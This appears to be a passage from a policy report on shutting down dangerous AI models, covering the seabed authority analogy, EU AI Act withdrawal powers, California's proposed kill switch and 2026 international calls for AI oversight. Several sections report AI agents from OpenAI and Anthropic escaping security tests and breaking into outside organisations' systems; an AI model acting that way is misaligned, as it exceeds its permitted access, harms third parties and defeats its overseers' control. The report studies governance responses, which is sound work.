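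*NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., passed an early check in June, and Legal 500 lists three more applicants for exploration licences. The United States has also begun leasing its own seabed, over which the Authority has no power. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reported on 20 November that a private company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, about 19 cents an acre.

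American officials told the Assembly in July that the Convention's mining rules are a contract among its members, and that other countries keep an older freedom to use the high seas. Most members reply that the Authority's control over the international seabed binds everyone. The United States accepts much of the rest of the Convention as customary law, which makes its position look selective. But it has objected to the mining provisions since the 1980s, and a state that persistently objects to a rule while it is forming has a serious argument that the rule does not bind it.

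The Authority could ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion. Members discussed this in July 2026 but could not agree on whether to request one or what to ask. An opinion would not bind the United States, but it might make banks and insurers more cautious.

### What the Authority can still control

The Authority has more influence over The Metals Company than over the American government, because the company's subsidiaries still hold exploration contracts with the Authority. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to 21 contractors asking about possible breaches, including any failure to accept the Authority's control of seabed mining. All of them reported none. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) attributes the resulting inquiry largely to NORI and its Tongan sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining.

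Greenpeace argues that the parent company's American application used data that its two subsidiaries had collected under their contracts with the Authority. This is plausible because only the subsidiaries had the right to explore those sites. It is for the inquiry to decide whether this would breach the contracts. The subsidiaries say the inquiry is unlawful because it bypasses the Commission's normal procedure, and they asked the Tribunal to suspend it. On 18 July the Tribunal's seabed chamber ordered the Authority to give them more information about the procedure and told both sides not to make the dispute worse.

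Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract anyway, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 20 July 2026* (2026) reports. Many governments said that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. The extension was fair to the company, which nobody had yet found in breach. Under the 1994 treaty, the Council must also grant an extension if a contractor has made good-faith efforts but could not finish for reasons beyond its control. Greenpeace warned that companies could take the absence of consequences as permission. The Council has given the Commission until the end of its July 2027 session to send the two companies the information they are owed. That deadline is only a few months before their parent company expects its American permit.

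Cancelling the contracts would remove The Metals Company's fallback if the American route failed, but would not stop that route. The Authority's members might be able to obstruct the American route themselves, because the company depends on businesses in other countries. Its parent is Canadian, and the ship that is to collect the nodules belongs to Allseas, which is based in Switzerland. Canada and Switzerland both belong to the Authority and could restrict what their companies do, and Switzerland supports a pause. The Metals Company is already trying to reduce its dependence on foreign processing by seeking American government money for plants in the United States.

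The American route has also changed the Authority's timetable. In March 2026 Carvalho said she wanted final rules by the end of the year, though she had earlier expected them to take several years. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* attributes this partly to Trump's policy. China calls agreement on the rules the best answer to countries that act alone. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition disagrees. She argues that the rules "will not bring unilateral actors back" and that the Authority should not race them.

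Wilson is probably right about The Metals Company, which has little reason to return to a slower procedure and pay royalties to the Authority. China's argument is stronger for companies that have not yet chosen between the Authority and NOAA, because some would accept stricter conditions in exchange for having most of the world recognise their title to the minerals. But hurried rules would lose much of their value if the Authority weakened them to compete with NOAA.

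The concessions of 1994 persuaded most other industrial countries to join, but not the United States. The Authority's members are still bound by an approval rule that two states can use against the other 34, while the United States, which is guaranteed a seat if it joins, issues its own licences. The founders of an AI body would face similar pressure to offer the leading AI countries special voting rights, and the United States has already rejected international oversight of AI. The founders could make any such rights take effect only when those countries join and lapse if they leave, so that the remaining members would not be left with rules written for an absent state.

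## The European Commission's power to withdraw an AI model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) in all 27 EU countries. This is the closest existing thing to an international shutdown power, and the Commission has not used it yet. The United States and China have no seat on the Commission, but their AI companies have to follow its decisions to sell in the EU.

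The Commission is the EU's executive, not an assembly of governments. Each country nominates one commissioner, but the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. National governments and the European Parliament approved the AI Act, which created the power, in 2024, but they do not vote on individual models. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it delegates the work to its AI Office, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The Office investigates, but the commissioners make formal decisions, such as imposing fines, and can do so by a majority of 14 out of 27.

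National representatives sit on a separate AI Board. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board has no veto. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If every measure needed approval at a Board meeting, a dangerous model could stay on the market for more than three months until the next meeting.

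The EU's governments avoided some of the problems of the whaling and seabed bodies by giving up case-by-case votes. No country can opt out of a decision, and a company gains little by winning over a few small states. But the default still favours the company, because its model stays on the market until the Commission acts.

### The steps to a withdrawal

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

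Under Article 90, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk to the EU. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 take part, and a third of the members can authorise a request for information. These thresholds come from *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

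The European Commission can ignore the panel's alerts or act without one, so the panel has much less power than the Seabed Authority's expert commission, and AI companies have less to gain from influencing it. Most of the panel's members are academics, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine.

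If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, which can include the source code. Without such tests, the Commission depends heavily on what developers report about their own models. It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

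The power to stop a model is in Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text, under which the Commission may request a provider to:

- take steps to comply with its duties
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

A recall goes further than a withdrawal, because the provider must also disable the model for existing customers.

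Only the second of these measures explicitly requires an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request a withdrawal without testing the model, as long as the request was "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably ask why the Commission had not tried a milder measure first.

A provider can avoid a measure by offering commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the case. This may fix a problem faster than a contested withdrawal would, but it lets the provider bargain over its restrictions.

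Article 101 backs the Commission's requests under Article 93 with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If that company earned €10 billion a year in the EU, mostly from a single model, paying the fine would cost less than withdrawing the model, so the fine alone may not be enough to make it comply. Open defiance is still unlikely, because the Commission could fine the company again and European businesses would hesitate to buy an unlawful product.

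### What the provider can contest

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can see the Commission's file and reply in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For other measures, the provider's rights come from Article 94, which applies the EU's general rules on product checks. Under those rules, a provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but in an urgent case the Commission can decide first and hear the provider afterwards.

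The provider can then ask the General Court, the lower of the two courts in the Court of Justice of the European Union, to annul the decision. The provider has about two months to do so. Either side can appeal the ruling to the higher court on points of law. The judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A court challenge does not suspend the decision. The company has to ask for a suspension separately and show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely accept lost income as irreparable. A full judgment often takes years, by which time a frontier model would probably be obsolete, so the ruling on suspension could in practice decide whether the model stays on the market.

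### Five months of questions

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. The Commission could not yet compel answers, because its enforcement powers started only on 2 August.

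The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data, so the number of companies contacted is a poor measure of how closely the Commission was examining dangerous systems.

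OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office asked them how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

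The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, 134 days after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

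This is slow, even allowing for the August start. The attacks had ended before the Commission could act, so the delay doesn't show how it would handle a continuing emergency. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to act early, predicted that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If the proceedings slip to late January, that period will be nearly over before they begin.

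### Models in testing and models abroad

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament say this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. One of them, Brando Benifei, led negotiations on the Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the law applies from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

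Article 55 partly supports Regnier, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

The answer may depend on whether the model has been released. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so the Commission has a good case if the company was already selling the model in Europe when the test went wrong. Its case is weaker for an unreleased model, and even if it won, there would be no product to withdraw. It might be able to fine the company, but the company could go on training the model and using it internally in the United States. An agent running there can still attack European computers over the internet.

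A provider could also leave the EU market. Leaving entirely would be expensive, but withholding one new model would cost much less because the company could keep selling its older ones. This would protect European users from misuse of the new model, at least through official channels, but would make it harder for the Commission to learn what the model could do.

The host state can cause the same problem. After the American export-control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos. An EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again, according to its report in The New Indian Express. The power to withdraw a model is therefore most useful as a way to pressure a provider into fixing the model. The threat has very little effect if the provider or its government has already decided to keep the model out of Europe.

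### Pressure from Washington and from companies

In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably add to the dispute.

There is no direct evidence that this pressure has delayed the AI cases. The Google fine suggests that the Commission will act against a large American company despite the political consequences. But withdrawing a widely used model would be harder than fining its owner, because European businesses would lose a tool they rely on. The EU depends heavily on American software, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) notes, so Washington could retaliate with more than tariffs.

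There is less evidence on lobbying. The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act and shelved a plan that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm. Both decisions helped the industry, but that does not prove the industry caused them. In individual cases, the structured dialogue gives a company an early chance to argue against a measure, and the AI Office may struggle to answer the company's technical claims. Benifei considers the Office badly understaffed. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on safety. The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125.

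Regnier answers such doubts by saying the rules are "fully fit for purpose". The Commission also announced 38 more staff in July and set up a confidential channel for whistle-blowers, which could help it check what companies report. Neither measure would protect it from a threat of tariffs. Commissioners would have to accept economic losses across the EU to enforce a decision about one model despite such a threat.

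### California's proposal to halt first

California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, is considering a faster procedure. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, including a "kill switch". He had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, and Newsom presented its proposals two days later.

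State officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News, they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

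Since California's order would take effect before a court reviewed it, a developer could not keep a dangerous model running just by suing. In the EU, too, a decision stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it. The larger difference is that the Commission normally gathers documents, hears the provider and may test the model before it decides, whereas California would issue the order first and investigate more fully afterwards.

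A short calculation explains the attraction. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the expected harm per day if it is, and *C* is the daily cost of a halt. If a halt would prevent all the harm, it is worth ordering when:

p × H > C

If a halt costs $20 million a day and the possible harm is $10 billion a day, halting is justified when the probability of harm is above 0.2%, so waiting for strong proof would be a mistake.

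The main risk with this calculation is that almost any suspicion will justify a halt if officials assume a large enough catastrophe. Officials would estimate both *p* and *H*, and nobody can yet measure either reliably. Requiring compelling evidence limits this risk only if officials have to write the evidence down and show it to someone outside the government. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence.

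A court could demand that record quickly, but judges would probably hesitate to lift an order in its first days. They would be weighing a company's lost income against an official warning of catastrophe, with little technical knowledge of their own. A fixed expiry date would protect developers better than a duty to lift the order when the danger has passed, because such a duty would let the officials who issued the order judge when the danger had passed.

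To issue orders quickly, authorities also need to learn of incidents quickly. The report proposes that developers tell the state about critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days. This would have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI went public within about two days of detecting suspicious activity. But it could help when a company tries to handle an incident quietly.

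The state would also license outside auditors to test models. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told the California Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies, so that developers would no longer choose their own. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that testing would cover training and development as well as deployment, which would bring the state closer than the Commission to the stages where the summer's incidents began.

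All of this needs legislation. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on "real shutdown authority" with lawmakers, who can introduce bills from 7 December. A California law could reach a developer's offices and staff directly, which the Commission cannot do in the United States, but Congress could override it.

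## The 2026 calls for an international AI institution

The European Commission has power over AI models only within the EU. Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, leaders issued three appeals for wider control of AI, and the UN Security Council held a meeting on the subject. None of the appeals would give states the power to order a halt, though the first describes a body that might later acquire that power.

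### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first appeal at the United Nations on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and its first 22 signatures, from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said 32 states and the Commission had signed by late November (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Those states make up about a sixth of the UN's members.

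The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Companies cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors, so governments would have to require it by law. Testing before release would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test.

The 2026 calls ask governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Such access would matter a great deal in a body that votes, because a country without its own experts has to rely on others to tell it what a model can do.

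The request relevant to shutdowns is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI crosses capability thresholds (measured levels of ability that trigger a duty or a review). Each of the institution's three functions could be strong or weak. Its standards might be binding or advisory. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or only publishing methods for national testers to use. The states it convenes might make decisions or only hold discussions.

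The text specifies no thresholds or voting rule and gives the institution no power to halt anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate the details. Researchers have proposed detailed answers, but the signatories adopted none of them. The vagueness probably made it easier for governments as different as those of Germany, Kazakhstan and South Africa to sign.

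An institution could be useful even if it could only convene meetings. In October, the Security Council had to vote before it could discuss Iran, whereas an institution that met automatically when a model crossed a threshold would not need anyone's permission. But someone would first have to report the crossing. If the threshold had been the ability to break out of a test environment and attack outside systems, nobody could have called the meeting in July until OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack. And unless the rules required otherwise, the model would keep running while the states discussed it.

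None of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) signed the appeal at its launch. India did not sign either, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Of the first 20 countries to sign, two were African and none was Latin American.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the signatories did not ask outright for AI development to slow down. Some critics want faster action. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before.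 He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions.

Spielkamp is right that a treaty would take a long time. But enforcing existing law is not necessarily quick either, since the European Commission needed months just to collect answers about the summer's incidents. Enforcing existing law also leaves most countries relying on decisions in Brussels and Washington.

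### The Security Council hears from the companies

Two days after the launch, the Security Council met to discuss AI. France convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members, so the Council heard from both companies involved in the July attack.

*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports Altman's warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Arab News quotes Altman as saying that laboratories in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone.

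The fourth speaker was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He told members that "the dangers are real and imminent". A former chief of staff at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, complains in IPS Journal that Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. Apart from the members' representatives, the Council heard from no women and from nobody in civil society or the Global South. It could have partly corrected this by inviting the panel's other co-chair, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

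The choice of speakers affected which issues the Council heard about. The Council deals with peace and security, so it had a reason to concentrate on loss of control, but its members heard almost nothing about jobs, discrimination or unequal access to computing power. The company heads were more believable on the danger, because they were warning about their own products, than on the remedy, because common standards would restrain their companies but could also burden smaller competitors.

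Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, responded to the warnings by promising to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The American representative opposed this.

### What Washington and Beijing want

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". He used "superintelligence" to mean frontier AI in general, as Trump had done in the General Assembly the day before. According to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, he said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

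That is a serious argument about accountability, since voters can remove a legislator more easily than an international official. Trump's reason had more to do with competition. He told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and that he intended to keep it there.

American policy has moved between restricting AI and encouraging it. The administration issued the Fable 5 order in June and also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight. Trump called the promises "morally binding".

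China publicly takes the opposite position. When Trump wrote in September that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. Lagardien (2026), in *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*, takes this as evidence that China wants AI regulated through the multilateral system. China has also proposed a series of international plans since 2023. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* describes the newest, a 38-country organisation called WAICO, which is meant to help developing countries build and use AI.

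Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) are more suspicious. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, they argue that China gains influence and markets by shaping the rules, even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive". Unlike Kratsios, they conclude that the United States should therefore take part in the negotiations.

China has not offered to let outsiders restrain a Chinese developer, which would be the best test of its position. WAICO spreads AI instead of limiting it, and China did not sign the Call for Control, whose signatories asked for the kind of UN-based institution that Chinese diplomats say they favour. Still, China has left itself more room to join such a body than the United States has.

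After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The American government announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement, as The Express Tribune reported, called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel is the main concrete result. It would have been useful in July if OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company and China had needed to know quickly that the American government was not behind the attack. But a government can use the channel to report an incident without agreeing to stop any AI system.

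### The Paris Call

The leaders and companies that met in Paris on 9 November dealt with shutdowns more directly. The Élysée, the French presidency, published their text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first signatories, listed in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), were nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. They did not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or any Chinese company. According to President Emmanuel Macron, 18 leaders of countries and 11 leaders of AI companies had signed by the end of the month.

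In the key clause, developers promise to implement "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The clause covers training and a company's internal use as well as public release. It therefore covers more stages than the European Commission's power, which mostly concerns models already on the market. It would also apply to the kind of testing that went wrong in the summer.

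But the clause leaves the company in control of the switch. It does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism, who else could order its use, or how an outsider could check that it works. A developer could build the mechanism, never use it, and still keep this promise. The words "within their control" also exclude stolen and published copies of a model. The signatories discuss published weights separately. Developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, but promise no particular response.

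Other commitments have similar loopholes. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", whereas the Call for Control asked for it to be mandatory. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For an American company, the effect of this promise depends mainly on the American government, which did not sign and whose own accord with the companies is voluntary. The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting serious incidents.

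The text sets no penalties or deadlines, but it includes some useful promises, such as publishing evaluation results in a standard format and giving whistle-blowers a confidential channel. OpenAI and Anthropic have also now publicly accepted that they should be able to shut a model down during training, which will make it awkward for them to tell a legislator that this is technically unreasonable.

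In a video message to a later summit, Macron said that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would turn a promise into a legal condition, but the principles would need rewriting first because a customs officer or a judge could not easily tell whether a developer had broken a duty to act "as appropriate".

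### Bridgetown and the UN's scientific panel

The summit Macron addressed was held in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, hosted by the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight.

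Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that could not manage this alone. Gill has said it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres told the summit he did not assume one model would suit every country. He wants national systems to be similar enough for one country to understand another's test results.

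Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that the hosts' final declaration is a political appeal, with no firm funding and no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his deadline falls to a successor whom the UN had not yet chosen when he set it. He said he would recommend that his successor make the subject a priority.

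High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Gill. Guterres has proposed a fund for training and equipment, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors.

Mottley made the summit's most concrete proposal about shutdowns. She wants her government to have an emergency switch for any AI it uses, and says that the right to cut off a model should be a condition of buying it. This would be much easier to arrange than a world body, since it needs only a contract. But Barbados is a small customer, and a large developer could refuse its terms. Buying together with other small states would help with that. Even then, the switch wouldn't stop an agent in California from breaking into a bank in Barbados that has never bought anything from the agent's developer.

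The UN has its own source of advice on these questions, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in early 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the support of about 61% of UN member states. The United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, and Paraguay voted against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

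The panel assesses existing research and does not test models. It published a brief on loss of human control on the day of the Call for Control, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies to engage with it. He could only encourage them because the panel cannot demand their data. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the panel's members warned before a UN meeting in July that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

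### Who should be in the room

Supporters' main argument for a UN agency is representation. Guterres says the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, and he notes that 111 of the countries at its first AI dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion of AI. People in those countries will live with the effects of decisions made in San Francisco and Beijing, so an agency that included them would have a better claim to speak for those affected than any smaller group.

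The difficulty is getting 193 states to agree. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called it "almost impossible". UN experts first met to discuss rules for cyberspace in 2004 and produced 11 norms of state behaviour in 2015, all voluntary. At that speed, an AI agency founded in 2026 to deal with today's models would finish its rules in 2037. The former OECD official in IPS Journal answers that governments can move quickly in a crisis, as they did in creating the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That is true, but its founders were a limited group of oil importers who wanted the same thing.

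She also suggests borrowing a voting rule from the OECD's convention against bribery. Its members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so a country cannot block a critical report about itself without an ally. The rule is clever, but in an AI body the United States and China might protect each other, because each would have reason to fear that a halt imposed on the other's developers would set a precedent for halting its own.

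Miliband's plan to work through the G20 would reduce the number of negotiators while still including the United States, China and India. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is smaller and has moved quickly before, but it excludes China. In either group, most of the world would be following rules that others had written. A small membership also doesn't guarantee a lasting agreement. In 2021, governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which would have limited how far large technology companies could cut their tax bills. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal when he returned to office, and the effort collapsed.

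Another group of countries could act without either AI power. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's argument that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil should join EU members in requiring safety tests and audits for access to their combined markets. The size of those markets gives the plan real leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, but less over developers that publish their models' weights. Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

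For that reason, the Indian Express commentator argues that no regime can succeed without China, the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier ability. A direct arrangement between the two would cover most of the systems a world body might want to stop. Wagman thinks they could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other, provided each was confident that the other was also constrained (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026).

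The main difficulty is meeting the proviso, because that kind of confidence has to come from inspection or from monitoring chips, and the two countries have so far agreed only to notify each other of incidents. They would also be deciding for all other countries, which would have no vote even if the two judged a model safe enough to keep because each was profiting from its own version.

Supporters of national regulation reply that a country can start today without waiting for an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt the usual objection that a country which slows down alone will lose its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods, so this learning saves them about seven months. If American companies held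 each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would learn from it six months later too, and the gap might hardly change.

The estimate covers delays in releasing models, which do not slow a company's internal work on more capable ones. According to the article, limits on computing power would use up part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Both conclusions depend on how much Chinese developers gain by following, which outsiders can only infer. If the conclusions are even roughly right, the United States has more room for stricter rules than its government claims. But national regulation cannot give a voice to people harmed by a model that another country chose to permit.

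### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford University, proposes an approach between national rules and a treaty. His article appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December and in Greek translation as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). He sees little hope for now that the United States and China will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, because mistrust hampers their talks. He therefore wants an organisation that sets standards and judges countries but has no inspectors of its own to send into companies.

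His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses countries' laws and regulators, and puts countries that fall short on a grey or black list. Banks then charge more to deal with listed countries or stop dealing with them, since a bank that mishandles a risky client can face enormous fines and lose access to dollars. The organisation has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

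An AI version would work in much the same way:

1. A group of countries founds it through a summit or ministerial declaration, which needs no treaty.
2. The members adopt standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.
3. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
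4. The organisation certifies the countries that comply and names those that do not.
5. Members trade AI technology only with certified countries. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines, for example, and South Korea its memory chips.

Trager thinks that governments could build this organisation in months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did. The organisation could check whether a country had adopted a standard by reading its laws, which are public, and could monitor compliance using data from the companies that supply computing power. It could also update its standards quickly, as the Financial Action Task Force did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

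The comparison with the Financial Action Task Force is weakest on where the pressure comes from. Countries obey the task force largely because they need dollars, and the United States has supported it from the start. An AI body would need the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and others to cut off the United States if Washington refused the standards. Those countries depend on American security guarantees and customers, and Trump has already threatened the EU over a fine on one company. Trager's plan could work on a middle-sized country that wanted to host a careless developer, but it is much harder to imagine it working on the United States, where most of the leading developers already are.

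Representation would also be a problem here. Forty members write the rules on money laundering for about 200 jurisdictions, and a grey listing can sharply reduce investment in a poor country that did not help draft them. An AI list could do the same to a country that lacked the staff to evaluate models, even if nobody there was building them.

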